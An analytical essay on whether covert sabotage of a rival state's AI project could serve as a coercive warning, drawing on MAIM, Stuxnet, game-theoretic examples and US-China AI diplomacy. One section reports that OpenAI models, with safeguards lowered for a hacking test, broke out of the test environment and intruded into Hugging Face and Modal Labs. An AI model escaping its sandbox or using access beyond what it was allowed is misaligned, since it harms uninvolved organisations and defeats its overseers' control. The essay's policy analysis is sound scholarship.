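Hendrycks and colleagues briefly compare covert sabotage of an AI project to Stuxnet. The comparison fits sabotage meant to delay a rival much better than sabotage meant to warn it. As long as Iranian officials blamed the centrifuge failures on other causes, the worm could keep doing damage, but it couldn't serve as a warning.

MIRI's essay argues that sabotage is more likely to slow an AI project than to stop it. It gives the example of Stuxnet, which probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Limited damage may also be easier to mistake for ordinary wear, so a small operation can fail both to deny the rival its goal and to make the rival suspect an attacker.

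Once Stuxnet was discovered, everybody else could read any message that Iran's leaders took from it, so it still wasn't a private signal. The leaders couldn't quietly change course without people wondering whether the worm had persuaded them.

A state could try to control when its rival learns of the sabotage by hiding it for as long as the delay was useful and then admitting it in private. The admission would show skill but less resolve, because the state had expected to stay hidden.

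A confession of AI sabotage is also open to doubt because even a state that had done nothing would be tempted to make one. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had, and that Washington might then be unable to trust those models for sensitive military work. A false claim could therefore do much of the damage of a true one.

### A message delivered to a company

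Iran's government ran the plant that Stuxnet damaged, but Delaney notes that in the United States many independent private companies make key decisions about AI development. He expects the US government to take a more active role if China starts sabotaging the companies' work. Until it does, evidence of sabotage meant to warn the president would be in a company's server logs.

The company and the government would each have part of the evidence. Suppose a foreign diplomat tells the State Department that his government is alarmed by a certain kind of AI research, and a month later a company in California loses a training run. The State Department doesn't know about the lost run, and the company's engineers don't know about the conversation. An American intelligence agency might know that foreign hackers had entered the company's network and say nothing, to protect its source.

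It isn't clear who would put these pieces together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that the US government has extensive experience of deterrence in other domains, but that no office is responsible for extending it to AI-specific threats such as model theft or sabotage of infrastructure. It suggests that independent researchers start by working out what level of American response should correspond to each kind of hostile action. A foreign government that wanted to send a graded series of warnings would have no such scale to guide it.

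Companies also have their own reasons to report sabotage or hide it. A company that is raising money may not want investors to hear that a training run failed or that an intruder got in. If it keeps quiet, its own government may never learn of the incident and so have no chance to read it as a message. But managers who have to explain an expensive failure might prefer to blame foreign saboteurs rather than their own mistakes, and officials who suspect this will be slower to believe them.

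The company may instead go public. Washington and Moscow kept the air war in Korea quiet for years because both governments wanted to and their own forces held most of the evidence. A company has to think about customers whose data may be at risk, and it may publish what it knows without realising that two governments would have preferred to handle the matter privately.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that leading Chinese AI firms have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks. News of sabotage at one of them would probably reach national leaders faster than news of sabotage at a company in California. American officials might therefore misjudge how clear a Chinese warning would be if they assumed it would be as clear as their own had been.

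### An intrusion with no state behind it

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intruder that had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and had reported the incident to law enforcement.

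The company's first suspicion was correct but incomplete. It believed that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole campaign, and it used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open model on its own machines.

Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the intruder, but thought it could be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open model without restrictions. Its disclosure named no country, group or company. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026), the chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought such a sophisticated agent had come from a frontier lab, though the disclosure doesn't mention this. On 20 July, Axios'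 *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company still had not publicly attributed the attack.

OpenAI said the next day that its own models had breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for an internal test of their hacking skills. The models became "hyperfocused" on finding the test's solution, broke out of the test environment and searched for it at Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role only that week. A week later, a second company, Modal Labs, said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems too, according to Fortune (2026).

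This intrusion into an AI company was sophisticated, but no government was behind it and it was not meant as a message. Delangue saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and apparently no person chose the target. Between 16 and 21 July, an analyst who knew only what Hugging Face had published could reasonably have wondered whether a foreign intelligence service was responsible, but any theory about what that service meant to convey would have been wrong.

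This could weaken a deliberate mark as evidence of sabotage. In the calculation above, investigators found something like a mark in only 0.5% of the failures that nobody had caused. If stray AI agents and ordinary criminals left similar traces in 5% of those failures, finding one would raise the estimated probability of sabotage to 58% instead of 93%. Each new source of intrusions also makes it harder to attribute any particular intrusion to the right state, as in the model by Baliga and colleagues.

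Hugging Face learned whose agents had entered its network within about a week, probably in large part because OpenAI came forward. Between rival states, coming forward might not have helped much. If the same agents had entered a Chinese AI company's network during a dispute over Taiwan, officials in Beijing could have taken the intrusion as a warning from Washington, even though nobody there had sent one. The true explanation, that an American company's software was trying to cheat on a test, would have sounded like a weak cover story. Now that such an incident has happened once, real saboteurs can offer the same explanation.

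### Can rivals see each other's projects well enough?

A target can understand sabotage as a warning only if it connects the sabotage with something it did. This is much easier if the saboteur judged the target's AI work correctly, but Arnold doubts that governments will. In his AI Frontiers essay, he imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and activate their sabotage plans, when China is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

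Arnold worries that mistaking a Chinese AI program for a bid for dominance could lead to retaliation, but sabotage based on that mistake would also fail as a message. Chinese leaders would know they had made no such bid, so they would look for some other motive, as Soviet leaders did after the American alert of 1973.

Arnold thinks such mistakes are likely for several reasons. Foreign observers can count chips and data centres, but this tells them little about advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that had required much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and intelligence services would have to watch many labs at once, including at least a dozen in the United States. Each side will also try to hide or understate its progress.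 And because a spy who monitors a rival's research can also steal it, monitoring may itself cause a confrontation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM's proposals for talks, transparency and verification would reduce the danger. They also name a red line they think rivals could see, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development fully autonomously. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough for a rival to act.

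This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger. It does less to show that a target would understand the sabotage, because poor visibility makes the message harder to interpret whether or not MAIM caused that poor visibility. Recursion is also hard to identify as a single event. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that a state could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a response, and MIRI's essay makes the same objection. A government that resorts to sabotage only after the twentieth step may be objecting to all twenty, but the target may see nothing special about the latest one and conclude that the failure had some other cause.

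Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs precise red lines. They point out that American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Ambiguity may well make a state cautious before it acts, but after a training run has failed, ambiguity makes it harder for the state to work out which of its actions provoked the sabotage, if any did.

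The target also needs to share some of the sponsor's assumptions about AI. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments don't yet operate on MAIM's principles and that most people regard training an AI model as a normal, legitimate activity. Delaney adds in his review that doubt about whether today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential figures in China than in America. A Chinese official with that doubt wouldn't think his country's AI project could threaten anyone's survival, so he might interpret American sabotage as an attempt to hold back China's economy.

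Inspections could clear up much of this confusion, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state must already be able to see whether its rival has crossed a line before it can threaten sabotage for crossing it, and inspections are supposed to make that possible. The essay concludes that a state might have to threaten other assets to obtain inspections, and that the rival would have good reason to resist such threats as blackmail. It favours drawing red lines earlier, around things that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Such a line would also help a target recognise a warning, because its leaders would know whether they had crossed it.

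Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, are less pessimistic about present conditions. They think visibility into AI projects is probably high for now, because frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch each other's progress and interfere with it.

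AI may make covert sabotage harder to attribute. Wildeford and Delaney note that advanced systems could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that confident attribution may become impossible. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, replied that they had confused attacks by AI systems with sabotage of AI projects, and that anyone can tell who launched a physical strike. That is a good answer for missiles, but it doesn't make covert sabotage any easier to attribute.

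*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the possibility that better AI surveillance will make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. Such surveillance would help a developer distinguish an attack from an accident, but it would also help the developer stop the attack. A sponsor can therefore send a covert warning by damaging a project only while the developer's defences can reveal the sabotage but not prevent it. The paper argues that if frontier projects also became very resistant to open cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

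## Would it be taken as a warning or only as an attack?

Suppose the target's leaders have worked out that sabotage ruined a training run and which government ordered it. They can change their AI program as the saboteur wants, or they can treat the sabotage as an attack, repair the damage and prepare for the next one.

Harm works as a coercive warning only if the target has reason to believe that complying will end it. The saboteur must also make clear what it wants and be able to do more harm if it doesn't get it. A family that expects a kidnapper to kill the hostage anyway has no reason to pay the ransom. Similarly, a government that expects sabotage to continue whatever it does would rather spend its money on guards than comply.

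### What the saboteur can usefully demand

The obvious demand is that the target shut down its AI program, but the target has little reason to comply. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND raised this problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, halting the program would have "essentially the same costs" as a successful attack on it, because the target loses the program either way.

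The target may even do better by refusing to shut down its program. Suppose the program is worth 100 and further sabotage has a 60% chance of destroying it. The target loses 100 for certain if it shuts down, but only 60 on average if it refuses. Refusing would still be slightly better if the sabotage were 95% likely to succeed.

Shutting down does save the money the target hasn't yet spent, so timing matters. In the earlier example of deterrence by denial, a project cost 40, was worth 100 and had only a 30% chance of success if rivals interfered, so no sensible government would start it. But a government that has already spent 35 of the 40 needs to spend only 5 more for a 30% chance of 100, so it will carry on. The prospect of sabotage can therefore keep a government from starting a project but fail to make it abandon one. A warning delivered by sabotage usually comes after the target has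 spent much of the money, because there has to be a project to sabotage.

A smaller demand is easier to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying threats to especially risky methods, above all fully autonomous AI research. Suppose giving up such research would cut the program's value from 100 to 70. The target now loses 30 by complying, but still loses 60 on average by refusing. The saboteur could also keep the larger demand and threaten something other than the AI program, but that risks a wider conflict.

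A saboteur can't make a limited demand until it knows where its own limit lies. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government use a scenario exercise to work out at what point and how it might block a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. Until the US government knows this, it can't tell China what to avoid. The report also warns that AGI may not emerge in a discrete or observable way.

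The saboteur's fears also limit what it can accept. Delaney lists the argument that an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than one Washington used to dominate China. A Chinese government that feared such an escape would have to ask for changes to the program itself, or for enough access to check that the program was safe, because a promise of good intentions wouldn't satisfy it.

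The target might find it harder to let inspectors in than to agree to a pause. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Chinese leaders who knew of this advice could reasonably suspect that an American demand for inspections was the first step in stealing their technology.

The target will also ask what the saboteur is doing with its own AI program. *Against racing to AGI* describes how people who favour racing rank the outcomes for each state. The best is to race while the rival holds back, followed by neither racing, then both racing, and the worst is to hold back while the rival races. The paper argues against this view, but the target's leaders may hold it. If the saboteur is still racing, it is asking them to choose the worst of the four outcomes, so the threatened harm has to make racing look even worse than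 that. If the saboteur offers to hold back too, they can have the second-best outcome, so a much milder threat might be enough.

MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, leaves room for an offer of mutual limits. MIRI's essay describes it as including limits on a state's own AI development as well as threats to make rivals accept the same limits. A state that sabotages a rival without limiting its own development is demanding that the rival fall behind.

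### Too much damage or too little

A warning also depends on the saboteur being able to do further harm. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do much more, because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Mazarr is much more doubtful, objecting in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

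These claims are compatible, because stopping an entire national AI effort is far harder than ruining the next large training run, and a saboteur that only wants to give a warning needs to threaten only the training run. But the target also has to believe that the saboteur would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American AI dominance to the risk of nuclear war. American officials who agreed would see a small act of Chinese sabotage as roughly the most Beijing was willing to do.

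In March 2026, Iran openly bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that a state at war will treat commercial computing as a target. But the recipient of a covert warning needs to judge whether a state at peace would follow quiet sabotage with missiles, and the attacks are little evidence of that.

The saboteur might try to remove the doubt by doing more damage at the start. But crippling a program makes it harder to coerce the target into changing it, because the target will comply only to protect what it still has. If the first attack destroys nearly everything, the saboteur has achieved denial for a while but has little left to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear efforts, which is an example of denial.

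Mild sabotage has the opposite problem, because the target may conclude that the saboteur couldn't do more or was afraid to. The target may also think the saboteur was testing its access before a real attack, in which case the sensible response is to find the way in and close it.

An invented example shows how both problems can arise. The program is again worth 100, and the saboteur demands that the target give up a third of what the first attack leaves. More damage makes the target more confident that the saboteur will destroy the rest if the target refuses. More damage also makes the target's generals and ministers angrier about giving in, which adds to the loss from complying.

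| Damage from the first attack | Value left | Chance the target gives to losing the rest if it refuses | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from complying, including anger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30% | 27 | 30 + 5 = 35 | Refuses |
| 40 | 60 | 60% | 36 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Complies |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 3 + 30 = 33 | Refuses |

The target gives way only after the middle attack, by a margin of 6. With a little more anger or doubt, it would refuse to give way after any of the three. The saboteur would have to choose the right size of attack without knowing these figures, using a weapon whose effects it can't predict well. A computer worm meant to ruin a week's work might ruin a month's work or none.

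The example also assumes that the target expects compliance to end the matter.

### Why the target may not believe that it will stop

The saboteur's promise to stop is probably the weakest part of the warning. Patell and Guest study a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They don't apply their argument to a saboteur's promise, but it extends to that case fairly naturally.

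In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an ability to get its way on everything that matters and to keep that position indefinitely. Its rival can start a preventive war at a cost of *c*, or accept the other state's promise of restraint. If the promise fails, the rival loses *V*. Patell and Guest let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains the advantage. The rival then expects to lose *pV* by trusting the promise, so it keeps the peace only if

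*p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

If the rival would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated, it will tolerate at most a 10% chance that the other state turns aggressive.

The target of sabotage faces a similar choice. Let *D* be its expected loss from refusing the saboteur's demand, *H* its loss from complying, *V* the further loss if the saboteur breaks its word, and *p* the chance of that. The target will comply only if *H* + *pV* is no greater than *D*, or

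*p* ≤ (*D* − *H*) / *V*.

After the middle attack in the table, *D* was 36 and *H* was 30. If the saboteur comes back and destroys everything the target has left, the target loses another 40. It should therefore comply only if it sees at most a 15% chance of this. If the saboteur might instead use the pause to build its own superintelligence and dominate the target, the further loss could be 500, and the acceptable chance falls to 1.2%. (Here *p* covers only the extra danger that complying creates, since the saboteur might win the race anyway.)

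Governments and their aims change (the type shift problem), and this can use up the margin quickly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the saboteur's government will soon be replaced, and a 50% chance that its successor would resume the sabotage. That alone makes *p* 15%, even if the current leaders are sincere and the target knows it.

The power shift problem is worse here than for most promises, because complying with the demand helps cause the shift. A target that slows its AI program becomes weaker relative to a saboteur that doesn't. The saboteur made its promise when the target could still catch up or retaliate, but would have to keep it when the target could do neither. Agreeing to let inspectors in, or not to harden anything against attack, also weakens the target by making the next attack easier.

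The saboteur can't solve this by spending money to show goodwill. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs can show resolve but are poor evidence of restraint. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend at least as much to look harmless. Similarly, a saboteur that plans to return gains a great deal if the target lowers its guard. An expensive act of sabotage may convince the target that the saboteur is serious, but it is no evidence that the saboteur will stop.

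A public promise would normally help, because a government that broke it would lose credibility with voters and other states. But a government that denies the sabotage can't publicly promise to end it. It could make a general promise never to sabotage AI programs, but if another unexplained failure occurred, its own public would have no reason to think it had broken the promise.

Patell and Guest think "reducible costs" are more promising. A state incurs these costs at the start and recovers them if it behaves well. For example, the United States might place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. For sabotage, somebody would have to decide whether the saboteur had caused a new failure before releasing or seizing the assets. The target might have to reveal its engineering secrets or intelligence sources to prove its case, and the saboteur could still dispute the proof,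 using the same deniability that made sabotage attractive.

The strongest assurance would be to make further sabotage impossible. Patell and Guest connect such guarantees with Thomas Schelling's observation that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A saboteur could hand over a list of every weakness it had found and every piece of code it had planted, but the target would have to believe that the list was complete. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty with proving that a country has no undisclosed AI systems, and proving that a network contains no undisclosed implants is no easier. A saboteur that did disclose everything would also give up its means of punishing the target for breaking the deal.

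Hendrycks and Khoja's own argument makes the assurance harder to believe. They say that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, and that American promises to use it peacefully wouldn't reassure Russia. If so, it isn't clear why Russia should believe an American promise that Russia could safely slow its own program.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. A target may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage, that the saboteur is on course to get it, or that the saboteur would exploit it. If the target thinks there is only a one in ten chance that domination is technically possible, the loss of 500 counts as 50, and the acceptable value of *p* rises from 1.2% to 12%. The assurance may also need to last only until the target can catch up. So a warning has the best chance with leaders who consider AI important enough to bargain over but don't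 think their country's survival depends on it.

### Harden, hide or hurry

Instead of giving way, leaders who think that survival is at stake and that the decisive moment is near can protect the program, conceal it or try to finish it before the next attack.

Suppose a project needs another 12 months, and its leaders estimate a 10% chance each month that sabotage will end it. If they carry on, it has a 28% chance of surviving. They could instead improve its security, or rush to finish in 6 months and accept a 20% chance that haste will wreck the project.

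| Response | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| Carry on for 12 months | 28% |
| Rush, and finish in 6 months | 43% |
| Harden while working, cutting the monthly risk to 3% and finishing in 15 months | 63% |
| Stop work for a year to harden, then finish in 12 months at a monthly risk of 3% | 20% |

Without the threat of sabotage, rushing would have been a mistake, because it would have cut the chance of success from 100% to 80%. The threat makes rushing better than carrying on as before. This is particularly awkward for a saboteur worried about safety, because the target may respond by building the same AI less carefully.

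This result depends heavily on short timelines. If the project needed another five years, its chance of surviving a 10% monthly risk would be only about 0.2%, and halving the time would raise that only to about 4%. Rushing could not save the project, so its leaders would have to harden it, hide it or negotiate. At the other extreme, Mazarr describes a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes and can then prevent the strike. A warning could therefore persuade the target to rush if it arrives when the target thinks it is close to superintelligence.

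Hardening is the best response in the table if the target can do it quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it can't, because protecting today's facilities would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind its competitors. The last row shows what happens if they are right and the project stays exposed in the meantime. They count the burden of hardening as a benefit of MAIM, because even a state that ignores every threat has to divert money from research to defence. This is a good reason to expect the threat of sabotage to slow AI development. But a target that slows down to build defences hasn't accepted the saboteur's demand, and it may speed up again when the defences are ready.

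The target may still do better by complying. If a limited concession leaves it a program worth 70, and quick hardening offers a 63% chance of one worth 100, it should concede if it is more than about 90% sure that the saboteur will then leave the program alone, but few governments would be that sure of a rival that had just attacked them.

Domestic politics adds to the pressure to refuse. Jason Ross Arnold observes in AI Frontiers that countering China's efforts to dominate AI is a rare point of agreement between Democrats and Republicans, so an American president who slowed AI development at China's demand could expect attacks from both parties. Wildeford and Delaney think opponents might portray even negotiation as giving in to blackmail. They add that anti-war feeling could instead push Washington to settle when it shouldn't.

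Hiding is harder to assess because it may hurt both sides. If the target moves its research to secret or scattered facilities, the saboteur has more trouble hitting them and seeing whether the target has complied. The saboteur may then attack a program that the target has already scaled back.

### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger of escalation, like poor visibility, on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They also reject the RAND critics' description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and the saboteur as defending itself.

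The target may see sabotage as aggression rather than self-defence, since, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, most people still regard training a model as legitimate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right in the long run. But a target judges sabotage by the norms it holds at the time, and a government that doesn't yet see its AI project as a threat will see its rival's self-defence as an unprovoked attack.

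Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect each side to scrutinise the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds in his later essay that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. During the Cold War, neither side could gain from striking first because the other could always retaliate, but MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

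This objection is strongest against physical attacks. If a government mistakes a cloud computing project for a bid for dominance, quietly ruining a training run is a much smaller mistake than bombing the data centre. But small mistakes can add up. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back AI by threatening sabotage, and as middling in a world of lightly regulated companies like today's. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower in the world with sabotage threats. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they describe the trade-off fairly.

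Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, starts from formal American and Chinese commitments not to preempt each other's AI progress. He doesn't think promises alone would be enough, so he also wants better intelligence, continued investment and, above all, resilience. States would hide, disperse and harden parts of their AI infrastructure so that nobody could disable it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over winning the race or restricting its pace.

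A target that disperses and hardens its AI program after sabotage would be following Mazarr's advice. But Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its program while ignoring demands for transparency and negotiation, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". A state that hardened its program only to avoid another attack could convince the saboteur that the first one was justified. Offering to negotiate while building the defences would reduce this danger, though the saboteur might see the offer as stalling.

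Mazarr's case depends partly on how AI develops. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one state absolute power. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking find no sense that a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that war gives even a perfect intelligence few chances of easy strategic victory. If policymakers agree, it says, they will have less reason for secrecy and speed. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) places MAIM amid "a great deal of hype" about what military AI will do to deterrence. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, questions the common view that the world is in an AI arms race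 that one side could win as early as 2030, and argues for restraint.

If these sceptics are right, targets of AI sabotage should have less reason to panic and more room to bargain. But governments would also have less reason to sabotage each other. When a government is worried enough to sabotage a rival's AI program, at least one side probably thinks the stakes are enormous, and Mazarr himself accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality. The saboteur may then be dealing with leaders who share its fears and are therefore least willing to trust its promise.

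On the evidence so far, the critics have the stronger argument about warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja show that the threat of sabotage could discourage some projects and slow others, but not why a target that had just been attacked would believe that complying would make it safe.

### What might make a warning easier to accept

The saboteur could send a private message with the sabotage, making a limited demand and stating what it would do in return. The message should arrive before the target's leaders commit themselves to retaliation. The Chinese remarks in Geneva, by comparison, came long after the United States had discovered the intrusions they seemed to explain. A private message also lets the target back down quietly, as Kurizaki describes. A company could drop one line of research and give its own safety concerns as the reason, but it could hardly close its largest data centres without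 the public asking why.

If the sabotage were limited and reversible, the target would still have something to protect and would have less reason to retaliate. For example, a saboteur might lock a developer out of a model and offer to restore access, instead of corrupting the model. The target could then check part of the assurance by seeing whether it got the model back. But the saboteur would gain little leverage if the developer had a good backup, and the developer might never fully trust a model that a hostile state had held. A pause in the middle of a campaign would be easier to observe. If the saboteur told the target in advance that it would pause for a month, and then did, the target would at least learn that the saboteur controlled the operation and could end it.

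Both governments could also proceed in small steps. If the target suspends one kind of research and the saboteur discloses one route into its network, neither loses much if the other cheats. In the inequality above, smaller steps reduce *V*, so the target can accept a larger chance of betrayal at each one. But this takes time, so it does little for a target that thinks a decisive breakthrough is only months away.

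If the saboteur had stated its red line beforehand, the target would know what the sabotage was about and might have avoided it. The ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja defend creates a further problem once sabotage begins, because a target that never knew where the line was will struggle to believe that moving back a little will be enough. Mazarr doubts that any obvious threshold exists, which is a reason to choose a rule that both sides could follow, such as a shared limit on fully autonomous AI research, instead of waiting for a threshold to become obvious. A mutual rule would also let the target's leaders present compliance as keeping an agreement.

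The United States and China have begun setting up a forum where they could discuss such rules. According to CNAS, their leaders talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. On 25 September, after another summit, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). As of early October, the next exchange was due by November.

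Red lines about superintelligence would require the two governments to agree on what they mean by the term. China's choice of a broader term suggests that they may not agree yet, though the difference may only reflect diplomatic preference. The channel is also too new for anyone to know how officials would use it in a crisis.

The most immediate use of a direct channel between the two governments might be to rule sabotage out. If an American company's AI agents accidentally entered a Chinese network, Washington could say so before Beijing concluded that it was sabotage. A government that had committed sabotage could use the same channel to admit it and state its demand. These uses may conflict, because if one side uses a channel meant for accidents to make threats, the other will find it harder to believe the next report of an accident.

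Private assurances through the channel would still be what Patell and Guest call "cheap talk", because a government gives up nothing by making them. But Patell and Guest think sustained diplomacy helps with the type shift problem, since each meeting provides some evidence about whether the other side's aims have changed. Regular talks can also show a government whether its rival believes its promises or is considering preventive action. A saboteur could thus learn that its target was preparing to retaliate or rush, and correct the misunderstanding.

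The two governments could also use the dialogue to exchange the pledges Mazarr proposes, in which each promises not to preempt the other's AI progress. Later covert sabotage would then be less effective as a warning, because the saboteur would have broken one promise and would need its rival to believe another, that the sabotage would stop.
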